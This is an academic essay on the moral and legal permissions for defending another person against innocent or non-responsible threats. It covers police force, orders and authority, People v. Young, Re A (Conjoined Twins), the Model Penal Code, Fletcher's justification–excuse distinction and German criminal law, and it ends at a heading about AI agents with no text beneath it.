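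Officers sometimes accept a risk to avoid killing. Miller describes how English police in the early 1980s cornered David Martin, a dangerous criminal who they feared was armed. He ignored their orders to surrender but made no hostile movement. They could have shot him but rushed him instead, and found that he had no weapon.

American police training often encourages the opposite attitude. Page quotes Seth Stoughton, a former officer who studies the use of force, on the "first rule of law enforcement", which is to go home at the end of the shift. She objects that training officers to fire before they can be sure of a threat puts the risk of mistakes on civilians. She argues that a democratic state may not treat its officers' lives as significantly more important than the lives of the people they police, because its authority depends on protecting everyone's basic rights.

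This suggests one reason a state might have less latitude than a victim. A government writing rules for its police has no life of its own to favour, so its position is more like that of the stranger at the well. It could still respect each officer's prerogative, but it could not claim an extra one for itself.

In the illustrative model, if officers on duty lost their prerogative to give their own lives extra weight, an officer could not kill one innocent attacker to save herself. Most people would find that far too demanding. To avoid this result, one must either let officers keep the prerogative or deny that killing an innocent attacker is as hard to justify as the model assumes. A policy of valuing officers and civilians equally doesn't settle whether officers keep the prerogative, because every civilian has one too.

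The legal philosopher John Gardner asked more of the police in *Criminals in Uniform* (2012). As Page explains his view, officers have a duty to protect civilians that resembles a parent's duty to a child, so a killing by an officer is among the worst there can be. Gardner compared even an officer who has to kill one citizen to save another to the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, who must choose which of her children will die. Page infers that his view would give civilians' interests much more weight than officers'. She accepts that a state may recruit officers on those terms if they know what they are agreeing to, but she denies that it must, since officers are the moral equals of the people they protect.

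Gardner's comparison fits the man outside the theatre better than it fits a murderer. A mother whose delirious son attacked his sister would not think of him as an enemy, and she would try everything else before hurting him. But the comparison doesn't settle which child she should save if everything else fails.

### Acting on an order

Suppose the officer's commander orders her over the radio to shoot. Parry argues in *Authority and Harm* that an order can sometimes make otherwise unjustified harm permissible, even when the people harmed keep their right not to be harmed. He relies on Joseph Raz's theory, which holds that one person has authority over another if the second will act better by following the first's directives than by relying on their own judgment.

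Whether someone may disobey a good authority's mistaken instruction depends on how clear the mistake is, not how large. In Parry's example, an investor does better overall by obeying an adviser who occasionally recommends an investment that loses a hundred dollars. The investor could detect these mistakes only by redoing the adviser's calculations, which he does badly, so he should obey even when the adviser is wrong. But if the adviser tells him to burn ten dollars, he may ignore the instruction because he can see at once that it is wrong.

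Parry uses the case of a volcano to apply this to harm. A government orders its citizens to dig trenches that will divert lava away from crowded areas. The trenches work only if everybody digs to the same plan. Sometimes the government will mistakenly order a diversion without enough reason, and the lava will kill innocent people. Parry thinks the citizens should still obey unless the mistake is clear, because more people would die if they made a policy of second-guessing the plan.

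One objection is that an expert's order only gives people a reason to believe that they are acting rightly. If the order is mistaken, they have an excuse but not a justification. Parry replies that many orders serve to coordinate people, and that the need to coordinate is a reason to act, not just a reason to believe. This is a good reply about the trenches, but it is weaker for an officer facing one man with a knife, because there is hardly anything to coordinate. The order would have to rest on her commander's better judgment, or on something the commander knows and she does not. If she sees the man drop the knife, the order to shoot is now clearly mistaken. An order would count for more if several marksmen had surrounded a building and none of them could see all of it.

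Miller thinks orders play a smaller role in policing than in war. He holds that soldiers, unlike police officers, give up their discretion over lethal force to their superiors. He makes a partial exception for mass violence, in which police may have to fire on command to be effective.

An order from the singer to her bodyguard is a much weaker basis for killing. She is not an impartial judge of whether she or the man should die, and there is no reason to think that a bodyguard who always obeyed his client would distribute harm better than one who used his own judgment. She can tell him not to defend her, and perhaps she can vest her prerogative in him, but neither power is authority in Raz's sense.

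Parry also argues that an order justifies only the people who receive it. If soldiers invade a neighbouring country because their legitimate government has mistakenly ordered them to, the inhabitants may fight back. Yet it seems wrong for an innocent man to fight an officer who arrests him on a mistaken order. Parry explains this by saying that the authority commands the man as well as the officer, and so gives him a duty to submit. This explanation does not fit someone in a psychotic episode who cannot understand commands, since an authority can hardly help him act better by giving him commands he cannot follow. Even for people who can understand, a duty to submit to being shot is much harder to defend than a duty to submit to arrest.

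### Legal standards and crisis calls

In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the US Supreme Court restricted the shooting of fleeing suspects. Miller summarises the ruling as allowing officers to use lethal force only if they need it to prevent the escape of someone they reasonably believe to be a significant threat to life or limb. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Court held that courts should judge police force by what a reasonable officer would have done, given the evidence available at the time.

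As described, neither standard depends on whether the dangerous person is responsible. A man's psychosis may be evidence of what he is about to do, but it does not by itself give him more protection than an equally dangerous murderer. The standards are therefore closer to Thomson's view than to McMahan's, although one can judge officers by the evidence they had and still think some of the killings are wrong.

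*What We Talk About When We Talk About Dignity in Policing* accepts that it may be reasonable to shoot a person who attacks with a knife, mentally ill or not, but suggests that further principles may limit what officers do beforehand. Miller describes a case from Victoria, Australia, in which two officers went into a betting shop during a robbery and one shot a robber who lunged at him with a hunting knife. The coroner concluded that they should have stayed outside, waited for help and tried to negotiate. The shot may have been necessary when the officer fired it, but only because of the avoidable earlier decision to go in. Waiting could be even more valuable with someone in a psychotic episode, who may be calmer an hour later.

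Officers can also mistakenly kill people who pose no threat. In one of Page's cases, police question a man who cannot hear them because he is listening to loud music. He reaches into his pocket for his phone, and an officer shoots him. A person who is too ill to follow instructions could easily be mistaken for a threat in the same way. In an experiment by Thomas Aveni, 307 officers watched videos of actors who turned and reached into their clothing in poor light, apparently during a burglary, mugging or robbery. The officers shot 38 per cent of the actors who turned out to be unarmed. The suggestion of a crime probably made them more willing to fire than they would be on a mental health call, but the experiment shows how unreliable officers' judgments about threats can be.

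Page would allow officers to fire on such uncertain evidence during a violent crime they know is in progress. She opposes a general policy of allowing this against people who are not being aggressive, unless the government can show that the policy saves enough lives and the police value civilians' lives at least as highly as their own. Her opposition also covers many people who resist arrest, since they may be protesting or panicking without meaning to harm anyone. She leaves mental-health crises for separate study, but her reasons seem to apply to them with at least equal force. She thinks a violent robber can lose some of his claim to equal treatment when officers decide who should bear a risk, but someone who is not responsible for his behaviour has done nothing to lose that claim.

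Page also cites a study of 419 incidents in Los Angeles in which people apparently tried to provoke the police into killing them. Only one officer was injured, and officers resolved 98 per cent of the incidents with no force or with less-lethal force. Because the study included incidents without deaths, it measures the risk to officers better than a count of deaths would. It is evidence against the assumption that officers who hold their fire in a crisis will usually be hurt, though it does not show that officers would have been as safe if they had never fired. People who want the police to kill them may also be less dangerous than a man who thinks he is fighting demons.

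Page mentions de-escalation, better training in resolving conflicts, and crisis teams of mental-health professionals among the measures that might reduce deaths. She treats their effectiveness as an empirical question. But if an officer knows that a crisis team is about to calm a man without hurting him, Eggert's version of the necessity requirement implies that the officer may not shoot him. Where a city has no team to send, shooting him may be the officer's only way to save a life. The city would then bear some responsibility for his death if it could have provided a team and chose not to.

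## What does criminal law allow a person who defends another?

People who defend a stranger often know little about the fight, and some help the wrong side. Courts have dealt with these mistakes in two main ways. The alter ego rule gives the defender the same right to use force as the person he is defending. If that person had no right to use force, neither did the defender, however convincing the scene looked. Under the reasonable-appearance rule, a court judges the defender by what he reasonably believed. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the common law followed the alter ego rule, but most American states now use the reasonable-appearance rule.

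The common law also once restricted whom a person could defend. A man could use force to defend his wife, child, parent or servant, and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone treated this as part of the man's right to protect what was his own. Under that rule, a stranger at the top of the well would have had no defence, but the victim's mother might have had one.

### Two men who helped the wrong person

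The New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Young* (1962) shows how harsh the alter ego rule can be. Two plainclothes detectives in Manhattan saw a man named McGriff arguing with a motorist. McGriff refused to get out of the road and a crowd gathered, so one detective identified himself and arrested him. McGriff resisted. Gerald Young came out of the crowd and punched the other detective in the head, and in the struggle Young fell on the arresting detective and injured his kneecap. Young testified that he had seen two middle-aged white men pulling at a crying black youth of about eighteen, whose trousers they had nearly pulled off. He did not know the youth and had not asked anyone what was going on.

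The trial court convicted Young of third-degree assault. An intermediate court threw out the conviction because it thought his mistake was reasonable, but the Court of Appeals restored it. The majority held that a person's right to defend someone else should ordinarily be no greater than that other person's right to defend himself. McGriff had no right to fight off a lawful arrest, so Young had no right to do it for him. Young's mistake didn't matter, because third-degree assault required only that he meant to strike the blow. The majority thought a more forgiving rule "would not be conducive to an orderly society".

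Judge Froessel, who dissented with one colleague, pointed out that New York already protected people who killed in another's defence because of a reasonable mistake. In an earlier case, a man saw his brother fighting two others and stabbed one of them to death, and the court said he should be judged by the situation as he found it. Young might therefore have had a better defence if he had killed the detective. Froessel wanted the lower court to consider whether Young's belief had been reasonable, rather than to acquit him outright.

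Froessel also asked what the public gained from discouraging people from helping each other, and the majority had no good answer. A man who reasonably thinks he is watching a beating will not realise that a rule against obstructing arrests applies to him, so the rule can change his behaviour only by making him reluctant to help anybody.

New York has since abandoned the rule. Under the current statute, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Self Defense & Other Justifications*, a person may use force when he reasonably believes it necessary to defend himself or a third person. A defender who started the fight normally loses this defence. In *People v. Walker*, where a man said he was defending his brother, the Court of Appeals held that a defender can still use it if the person he helped started the fight, as long as he had nothing to do with the original conflict and no reason to know who began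 it (New York Appellate Digest, 2015). Young could now try to persuade a jury that his mistake was reasonable.

In England, Gladstone Williams did much the same thing as Young and won his appeal. According to e-lawresources' case summary, *R v Gladstone Williams*, he saw a man attacking a youth, ran over and hit the man. The youth had in fact just mugged somebody, and the man had wrestled him to the ground to stop him from escaping. A jury convicted Williams of assault causing actual bodily harm after the judge told them that his mistake had to be reasonable. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, explained that the unreasonableness of a belief can be evidence that the defendant did not really hold it, but a defendant who did hold it is entitled to be judged by it.

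This goes further than the reasonable-appearance rule, and it is still the law in England. E-lawresources' *Defence of Mistake in Criminal Law* states that the belief must be honest but need not be reasonable, and vLex's *R v Williams (Gladstone)* quotes a later judgment, *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police*, as stating that courts now accept the rule in criminal law. An English jury would have to acquit a man in Young's position even if his belief that the youth needed defending was foolish, provided that he held it sincerely and used no more force than it would justify.

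The stranger at the top of the well can see that the falling person is innocent and that she will kill the man below. Because he has made no mistake, the alter ego rule and its rivals all allow him to fire if the victim would be justified in firing. The rules differ over who bears the risk of error, but all are based on the assumption that a stranger may generally do for a victim what the victim may do for himself.

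### The Model Penal Code, element by element

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) spells out that assumption. The Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and scholars, adopted the Code in 1962 as a model for legislatures. The Code is not itself law anywhere, but by 1984 it had influenced the new criminal codes of thirty-four states, according to the Institute's director.

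Section 3.05 sets three conditions for using force to protect somebody else. The first is that the Code's ordinary rules of self-defence, in section 3.04, would justify the defender in using the same force to protect himself against the injury he believes threatens the other person. Those rules permit force that he believes is immediately necessary to protect himself against another person's unlawful force. They permit deadly force only to prevent death, serious injury, kidnapping or rape.

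The person he is protecting must also be one who would be justified in using that force. This requirement keeps the central idea of the alter ego rule but applies it to the facts as the defender believes them to be. Young thought that two men were beating up a youth. A youth being beaten could lawfully have fought back, so Young would have met the condition even though McGriff himself had no right to resist.

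Finally, the defender must believe that his intervention is necessary. If he can see that the victim has already got away, he has no justification for hitting the attacker.

A victim who knows that he can retreat in complete safety must normally do so before using deadly force. A defender does not have to retreat merely because he could do so safely himself, since that would leave the victim in danger. But if he knows that the victim could escape in complete safety, he must first try to get the victim to leave. In Benbaji's example, a fast runner stays to fight a psychotic man whom he could easily outrun. Under this rule, an observer who knows this must at least shout to the runner to flee before shooting the attacker.

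The Code originally required only that the defender hold these beliefs. Under section 3.09, however, a defender who was careless in forming them can still be guilty of an offence for which carelessness is enough. If he negligently mistook an undercover officer for a murderer and killed the officer, a court could convict him of negligent homicide but not of intentional murder. A mistake about the law does not excuse him. Some states set a stricter standard. New Jersey's version, in Justia's *Use of force for the protection of other persons* (2023), requires the defender to believe reasonably that the victim would be justified and that intervention is necessary. Pennsylvania defines "believes" as "reasonably believes", according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Pennsylvania Crimes Code*.

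Hawaii dropped the Model Penal Code's condition about what the defender could do to protect himself. The commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Use of force for the protection of other persons* (1972) explains that a child or an invalid may need more protection than the defender would in the same situation. The change may make little difference, because the Code's test already concerns the injury that threatens the victim, not what the same blow would do to a stronger person. But it makes it easier to see that the defender's justification in Hawaii depends entirely on whether the victim would be justified and whether help is necessary. One defendant there dragged a woman by the hair and argued that he was protecting his girlfriend. He lost because his girlfriend was already the aggressor.

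Neither version requires a relationship between the defender and the victim or a request for help, so a stranger may defend someone who is unconscious. The three conditions also do not mention a victim who refuses help, such as Parry's pacifist in the lift. As for the victim, the Code requires only that he would be justified in fighting the murderer, and the pacifist would be, whether or not he wants to fight. The Code therefore gives victims less control than most of the philosophers do.

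### Attackers who are insane or very young

The answer now depends on when a victim may use force, which in the Code depends on whether he faces "unlawful force". Under Section 3.11, this includes an attack by a psychotic man, even though he would not be guilty of a crime. Force is unlawful if the person it is aimed at has not consented and it is a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as battery), or would be one if the attacker did not have a defence such as lack of mental capacity, duress or youth. Only a defence that amounts to a privilege to use the force makes it lawful. New Jersey has enacted nearly the same words (FindLaw, 2024).

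The man who runs at the singer with a knife is therefore using unlawful force, although his psychosis would give him a defence in court. The driver whom a villain has drugged is also using unlawful force. The singer may kill the man if she has to, and so may her bodyguard, a police officer or a passing tourist. The defender doesn't need a contract or an official role. Alexander's lesser-evil test, by contrast, would normally not allow the tourist to shoot him.

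The definition also determines who may fight back. If the tourist is justified in shooting, he has a privilege to use that force, so it is not unlawful, and the attacker's brother may not shoot him to prevent it. If the brother knows all the facts but thinks the law forbids anyone to kill a mentally ill attacker, he has no justification under section 3.09, because his mistake is about the law. Thomson would give the same verdicts. They conflict with Quong's idea that an innocent threat and her victim may each fight the other. The Code does not settle whether anyone owes the attacker's family compensation, because section 3.01 preserves any civil claim they might have.

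### Does a falling person use unlawful force?

It is much less clear that the definition covers somebody who is merely falling. One could argue that it does, because the Code includes the absence of intent among the defences that leave force unlawful. The Code also defines an act as a bodily movement "whether voluntary or involuntary", as the UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* extracts show. A woman whom the wind blows onto a man does move, and one could say that only her lack of intent and control keeps the collision from being a battery.

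On the other hand, section 3.11 refers to force that a person employs and directs against someone, and the falling woman does neither. The Code also requires a voluntary act for every offence, so her fall is not a crime for which she has a defence. This second point is weaker than it looks, because intent is also usually part of a crime, and the drafters still listed its absence as a defence.

Sleepwalkers make it hard to hold that involuntary movements are never unlawful force. The Code classes movements during sleep or hypnosis as involuntary, so on that view section 3.05 would not permit anyone to stop a sleepwalker from stabbing a child. A court could say that the sleepwalker employs force because he wields a knife, whereas the falling woman wields nothing. It would then have to decide how to treat McMahan's hypnotised man, who throws himself off a roof and uses only his own body.

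If the falling woman is not using unlawful force, the stranger would need section 3.02, the Code's general defence for choosing the lesser evil. This requires the harm he avoids to be greater than the harm the law he breaks is meant to prevent. One death is not a greater harm than another, so he could not fire to save one man, though he might be able to fire to save two. The victim would be in the same position, because section 3.02 covers harm "to himself or to another". Depending on how a court read the definition of unlawful force, both would be justified in firing or neither would. The Code's justifications have no equivalent of Davis's view that the victim may kill the falling person and the stranger may not.

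### The conjoined twins

In September 2000, English judges had to decide whether third parties could lawfully kill a conjoined twin who was endangering the other twin without doing anything. Sir Henry Brooke, one of the three judges who heard the appeal, recalls in *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case* (2015) that the twins were born on 8 August at St Mary's Hospital in Manchester, where their mother had been admitted from Malta after an ultrasound scan.

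In *Re A (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), the Court of Appeal considered whether doctors could separate conjoined twins, whom it called Jodie and Mary. Each had her own brain, heart and lungs, but Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive. She survived because Jodie's heart pumped blood to her through a shared artery. Doctors expected the strain to make Jodie's heart fail within three to six months, or perhaps a little longer, and both girls would then die. Separating them would give Jodie a good chance of a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes. Their parents, devout Roman Catholics, could not consent to killing one daughter to save the other, so the hospital asked the court for permission to operate.

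The trial judge allowed the operation. He reasoned that the surgeons would only be withdrawing Mary's blood supply, much as doctors may stop feeding a patient who will never regain consciousness. This is rather like saying that Thomson's violinist has no right to stay plugged in. The Court of Appeal rejected the judge's comparison because the surgeons would have to cut into Mary's body and then clamp the artery, which were positive acts that would kill her. Brooke LJ concluded that the operation would be murder unless the surgeons had some justification.

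All three judges held that the operation would be lawful, but their reasons "could not have been more different", as the Australian judge Michael Kirby later put it. Ward LJ first argued that the doctors had a duty to Mary not to operate and a duty to Jodie to operate. Since they could not fulfil both, he thought the law had to let them choose the lesser evil.

Ward LJ then compared the operation to self-defence. He said Mary was killing Jodie as surely as a slow drip of poison would. He thought it wholly inappropriate to call Mary an unjust aggressor and accepted that she was doing nothing unlawful, but he denied that this mattered. A six-year-old boy shooting at everyone in a school playground would be too young to commit a crime, he said, yet it would be lawful to kill him in defence of the others. He saw no essential difference between this and the doctors coming to Jodie's defence, and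 he called their justification "quasi-self-defence".

Ward LJ's comparison of Mary to the boy shows that a third party's justification need not depend on the threat's guilt. It shows less convincingly that the threat need not act. The boy is firing a gun, and only his age stops this from being a crime, whereas Mary was doing nothing except staying alive. Private defence is traditionally available only against someone who is attacking or about to attack, as the University of Cambridge's *criminal law* page on the case explains. If Ward LJ was right to relax this requirement for Mary, it is hard to see why the requirement should protect a falling person.

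Ward LJ also explained why English law does not normally let people kill the innocent to save themselves. Its policy is to prevent anyone from acting on a judgment that their own life, or a loved one's, is worth more than somebody else's. That policy comes close to rejecting prerogatives outright. It also suggests that the surgeons were better placed than a victim would have been, since they had no personal stake in the outcome and owed a duty to each child.

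Brooke LJ relied on necessity, which, unlike private defence, does not require unjust aggression. His main obstacle was *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. The court convicted them of murder and asked who could judge such a necessity or measure the comparative value of lives. Brooke LJ answered that nobody had to select a victim here, because Mary's condition already meant she would die early. He then applied three requirements from the Victorian jurist Sir James Stephen. The act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than is reasonably necessary, and the evil it inflicts must not be disproportionate to the evil it avoids.

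Robert Walker LJ was also willing to extend necessity to cover the case. He thought it would be absurd to call Mary an unjust aggressor, although he saw the operation as partly protecting Jodie from an invasion of her body. He emphasised that the surgeons' purpose was to save Jodie, not to kill Mary. He held that the operation was in both girls' interests because it would give each of them a separate body. The other two judges denied that it was in Mary's interests, and it is hard to see what she would gain, since she would have her own body for only a few minutes.

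The Archbishop of Westminster told the court that one should never aim to cause an innocent person's death, and that a duty to save one child could not justify a lethal assault on another. The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids intentional killing but makes an exception for defending people against "unlawful violence". Jodie's own lawyers conceded that Mary was not being violent. Brooke and Robert Walker LJJ replied that the Convention forbids only killing whose purpose is to cause death. A stranger who fires a ray gun at a falling woman would find this reply harder to use, though he could say that his purpose is to stop her and that he would be glad if she survived.

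*Re A* supports the stranger's case less than it first appears to. Both twins would have died without the operation, so the surgeons could save one life instead of none, whereas the stranger can save one person only by killing another who would otherwise live. Ward LJ limited the decision to cases in which one person's survival will inevitably kill another within a short time, the second can live independently, and the first cannot do so whatever doctors try. A falling woman who would survive her landing does not meet the last condition. But neither does the boy in the playground, who might have lived another eighty years. If the argument from self-defence is sound, it justifies killing in more cases than Ward LJ was willing to authorise.

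### A permission that depends on the victim's

Under the Model Penal Code, a defender may use force only if the victim would be justified in using it. The victim may use force because someone is threatening him with unlawful force, and a stranger can act on that fact too, so the defender does not inherit anything personal to the victim. The requirement that the victim be justified stops people from helping aggressors. The defender's permission can therefore depend on the victim's without coming from any special concern the victim may have for his own life. According to the encyclopedia article *Justification*, Blackstone thought that defending others was justified while self-defence was only excused, so on his view the helper had the better defence.

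This may tell us little about morality, because lawmakers have a practical reason to ignore an attacker's responsibility: defenders, like police officers, seldom have time to judge it. Lawmakers would have this reason even if Davis or McMahan were right about what a fully informed stranger may do. The reason hardly applies to a woman blown into a well by the wind, because anyone at the top can see that she is not to blame. The Code provides no clear rule for her case.

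## Is the victim justified or only excused, and what follows for helpers?

Few people today support Blackstone's ranking, in which the helper is justified and the victim merely excused. Lawyers more often derive the helper's position from the victim's defence, and the American legal theorist George Fletcher gave the best-known rule for doing so. According to Schopp (1993), in *Justification Defenses And Just Convictions*, Fletcher thinks a justified act is right because it serves a superior right or social interest. Anybody may promote that interest, so other people may help a justified person and nobody may resist. An excuse, which depends on something personal such as insanity, leaves the act wrong, so helpers need an excuse of their own.

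Fletcher infers that at most one side in a violent conflict can be justified. If both sides were, each would be resisting a justified act, which nobody may do. He thinks this helps prevent violence, because the law never gives both sides a right to keep fighting.

### The attacker in the lift

In a case Fletcher first published in 1973, a woman's psychotic companion attacks her in a lift. Everyone assumes that she may defend herself, he writes in *The Psychotic Aggressor* (1993), but people disagree about whether her defence is right or only free from blame. Suppose a third passenger, who is in no danger, has a gun. If the woman is justified, he may shoot the attacker, who has no right to fight back. If she is only excused, her excuse does not extend to the passenger, and the attacker may be entitled to defend himself against her.

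Fletcher's encyclopedia article *Justification* and the Model Penal Code both call the victim justified because the attacker's insanity excuses him without making his assault lawful. Fletcher and Chiesa (2009), in *Self-Defense and the Psychotic Aggressor*, base her right to defend herself on her autonomy. By wrongfully invading it, the attacker weakens her duty to show consideration for his own autonomy. He cannot expect her to take his insanity into account during the attack, though he can plead it at trial. On this view, third parties may intervene on her behalf.

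The argument depends on a wrongful attack, but the woman falling down the well does nothing, unlike the man in the lift, who at least acts with a purpose. Wallerstein (2005) argues that the leading theories fail to justify self-defence satisfactorily, especially against aggressors who are not culpable or not even agents. If the falling woman does not wrongfully invade anyone's autonomy, the victim below seems to have only an excuse under Fletcher's scheme. Shooting her would then be unlawful force against an innocent person, so she could justifiably shoot him first, and the stranger at the top of the well could help her.

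English common law once excused some killings in self-defence. A man who killed in a sudden brawl, after retreating as far as he could, might plead *se defendendo* ("in defending himself") and so escape execution, though he forfeited his property. According to Fletcher, the plea rested on the man's need to save himself and did not imply that the killing was right.

### A permission that fits neither category

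People who base the victim's permission on a prerogative think he does nothing wrong, so they cannot call him merely excused. But they think the falling woman may resist and that a stranger might not be free to help him, so his permission is not a justification in Fletcher's sense either.

| | Fletcher's justification | Excuse | Prerogative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the victim act wrongly by firing? | No | Yes, but without blame | No |
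| May the falling woman resist? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May a stranger fire for the victim? | Yes | Not without a defence of his own | Not without a justification of his own |

Schopp gives a good reason to doubt Fletcher's premise that a justified act is right and not just tolerable. A police officer enters a house where a six-year-old has found a loaded gun and killed his sister, apparently thinking it was a game. The boy laughs, points the gun at the officer and starts to pull the trigger. The officer may shoot, but most people would admire him if he took the risk and held his fire. If justified acts were always the best acts available, holding his fire could not be better than shooting. Schopp concludes that a justification creates an exception to a prohibition, which means only that the act is permitted.

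Even a mere permission could be one that everybody shares. Waldron's *Self-Defense: Agent-Neutral and Agent-Relative Accounts* (2000) draws on Hobbes, Locke and the criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish to examine whether, when a court acquits someone because a killing was justified, the killing must be justified from a point of view beyond the killer's own, such as society's or God's, or whether the justification can be agent-relative.

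Hobbes is the best precedent for an agent-relative permission. Ristroph (2009), in *Respect and Resistance in Punishment Theory*, points out that Hobbes thought people could coherently have a right to resist justified punishment. An executioner and a condemned man could therefore struggle with each other without either acting wrongly. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes also denied that anyone is at liberty to resist the sovereign's sword in defence of another man, guilty or innocent. The condemned man may therefore resist a justified executioner, but nobody else may resist on his behalf. The last column of the table shows the same pattern, though Hobbes barred outsiders from helping in order to protect the sovereign's power, and the well case involves no sovereign.

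Locke appealed to a law of nature that binds everyone and gives priority to the safety of the innocent when not everyone can survive. A stranger can apply that law against a murderer just as the victim can, but it gives no guidance in the well case, where both people are innocent. Finkelstein (1996), in *Self-Defense as a Rational Excuse*, places Kadish in the modern majority who regard self-defence as a justification. Calling self-defence a justification does not settle Waldron's question, because a justification based on the victim's rights could be open to anyone who protects those rights or only to the victim.

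Finkelstein thinks the problem is partly verbal. In criminal law, calling an act justified implies that the law encourages it, whereas in ordinary speech and most moral philosophy it implies only that the act is permitted. She proposes an intermediate category, the "rational excuse", for sane and responsible people whose reason for acting exonerates them although the law does not endorse what they did. She developed it with cases like Judy Norman's in mind. Norman killed her violent husband while he slept, and the courts denied her a claim of self-defence because he posed no imminent threat. The category also fits a victim who aims his ray gun calmly, since he cannot plead panic or mental disorder.

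However, Finkelstein's suggested rationale, that defending someone else can have moral priority over defending oneself, would not exclude strangers. This rationale is close to Blackstone's view and the reverse of Davis's. In the well case, this priority doesn't help the stranger, because he would be defending someone else whichever person he saved.

Fletcher could still object that permitting both sides to fight abandons the law's aim of preventing violence. This matters little between the victim and the falling woman, because one of them will die whichever one yields. It matters more once helpers arrive, because two strangers could then shoot each other as well. A prerogative that belongs only to the victim keeps strangers out of the fight, an advantage that vesting would lose.

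### Four people under German law

*Private Self-Defence and Necessity in German Penal Law* notes that German criminal theory ties self-defence and necessity closely to the distinction between justification and excuse. It is therefore useful to apply the *Criminal Code* (1998) to a case in which the victim, the victim's spouse, a hired guard and a stranger each have a chance to shoot.

In the lift, all four are in the same position. Under section 32, necessary defence against a present unlawful attack on oneself "or another" is not unlawful. Under section 20, a person with a serious enough mental disorder acts without guilt, but their attack is still unlawful.

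In the well case, a court would first have to decide whether falling on somebody is an attack. If it is not, anyone may invoke the justification of necessity under section 34 to protect anyone from danger. But the interest the defender protects must substantially outweigh the interest he harms, and one life does not substantially outweigh another. On that reading, none of the four is justified in shooting the falling woman.

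Section 35 then excuses some of them. A person acts without guilt if he commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty that threatens himself, a relative or someone close to him, and that he cannot avert in any other way. This covers the victim and the spouse. The Code defines "relative" broadly to include siblings, fiancés, foster parents and former spouses, and it would also cover the estranged father whom Lazar's argument leaves out.

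The guard is not a relative, and a contract alone does not make him close to his client, though years in her service might. If he put himself in danger, he could claim the excuse for protecting his own life. But section 35 withholds it from people who could be expected to accept the danger, for example because they caused it or because of a special legal relationship. A police officer's duties look more like such a relationship than a private contract does. The stranger has neither a justification nor an excuse, even if his motives are good.

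| Person | Shoots the attacker in the lift | Shoots the falling woman | Throws the victim a gun at the well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Justified | Excused | Does not apply |
| Spouse | Justified | Excused | Excused |
| Hired guard | Justified | Guilty, unless close to the victim | Guilty of aiding, unless close to the victim |
| Stranger | Justified | Guilty | Guilty of aiding |

The list of people whom section 35 protects resembles one that a defender of partiality might draw up, but unlike a prerogative, the excuse leaves the victim's shot an unlawful attack on the falling woman. On the wording of section 32, the stranger may therefore kill the victim to save the woman, but he would commit a crime by killing the woman to save the victim. If the victim and the woman had matching prerogatives, he would not be justified in killing either.

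Alexander leaves open whether the victim has an excuse or a personal permission. He is right that the answer makes no difference to a stranger who wants to shoot on the victim's behalf, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to protect the falling woman or who supplies the gun.

### Handing the victim a weapon

Under the German Code, a person is liable as an aider if he intentionally helps someone else to commit an intentional, unlawful act. The person he helps need not be guilty. Under Section 29, each participant's punishment depends on his own guilt, regardless of the guilt of the others.

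The woman in the lift is justified, so someone who slides her a knife is not aiding an unlawful act. But if the victim in the well is only excused, a stranger who throws him a ray gun is aiding an unlawful killing, and the victim's excuse does not cover the stranger. A court would have to reduce the stranger's sentence because he only aided the killing, for instance from life imprisonment to a term of at least three years. If the victim's wife threw the gun instead, she would also be aiding an unlawful killing, but section 35 would excuse her too, because she was acting to save a relative.

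Fletcher reasons the same way about someone who shouts encouragement to an insane attacker. The attacker has an excuse, but the person shouting has none and is helping with an unlawful assault. Another approach, under the Model Penal Code, is to treat the attacker as someone else's innocent instrument. Fletcher finds this awkward because the Code would then require the person shouting to have caused the assault, and encouragement is rarely enough to do that.

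Even when the victim is justified, the helper may not use every means available. In Schopp's example, a gunman on a rooftop is shooting at a man in the street. You may lend the man a rifle to shoot back, but you may not blow up the building and everyone in it. Because the man is justified, help that would otherwise be legal does not become a crime by assisting him, but his justification does not legalize help that would be a crime anyway.

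A prerogative makes the supplier's position harder to classify. The victim does not act wrongly, so the supplier is not an accomplice to a wrong. But the supplier may still wrong the falling woman, because he has no prerogative of his own to weigh against her right. A neighbour who only hands back a gun the victim dropped seems less open to this complaint, because the victim already had the means to defend himself. A law based on prerogatives would have to judge suppliers by what they contributed, since it could not derive their guilt from the victim's.

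### Critics of the link

Joshua Dressler and Kent Greenawalt both reject Fletcher's view that if one person is justified, nobody else can be justified in resisting. Dressler uses a case in which two people from a sinking ship reach a plank that can hold only one. Arguably, each may fight for it. Greenawalt points to prisoners who escape to avoid imminent violence. They may be justified in fleeing, and the guards may be justified in stopping them. If either case is sound, a person can be justified even though someone else may resist, and we cannot infer from one side's justification that everyone must support that side.

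Schopp defends a narrower rule, under which you may duck or run from force that a justification defence makes lawful, but you cannot cite that force to justify otherwise illegal force of your own. The swimmers do not break this rule, because any permission each has to fight comes from their desperate situation rather than from what the other does. The guards do not break it either, because their authority to use force comes from statute.

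In Dressler's hardest case for Schopp, a dam has burst, and a man can save 1,000 townspeople only by setting off an explosion that will turn the water towards a lone farmer. The farmer can survive only by shooting the man first. Schopp imagines that an onlooker could fire the shot instead of the farmer. The onlooker may not save one person if 1,001 others will die as a result, and Schopp asks what legal difference it can make if the shooter is also the person in danger.

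This is Thomson's argument against Davis in a legal setting, and Davis's answer can be given here too, that the farmer's life has a special value to the farmer himself. Schopp partly concedes the point. He admits that his verdict is unfair to the farmer, and says most people would call the farmer heroic for holding his fire but an onlooker who did the same merely responsible. He thinks this affects how we judge people, perhaps through excuse or mitigation, but not whether the shot is justified.

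The flood is a poor test of that denial because of the numbers involved. Few defenders of prerogatives would let anyone count his own life for more than a thousand others. With Schopp's substitution at the well, the onlooker has to choose between one life and another, and the victim's stake in his own survival could be enough to make the difference.

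## Could an AI agent act on its principal's permission?

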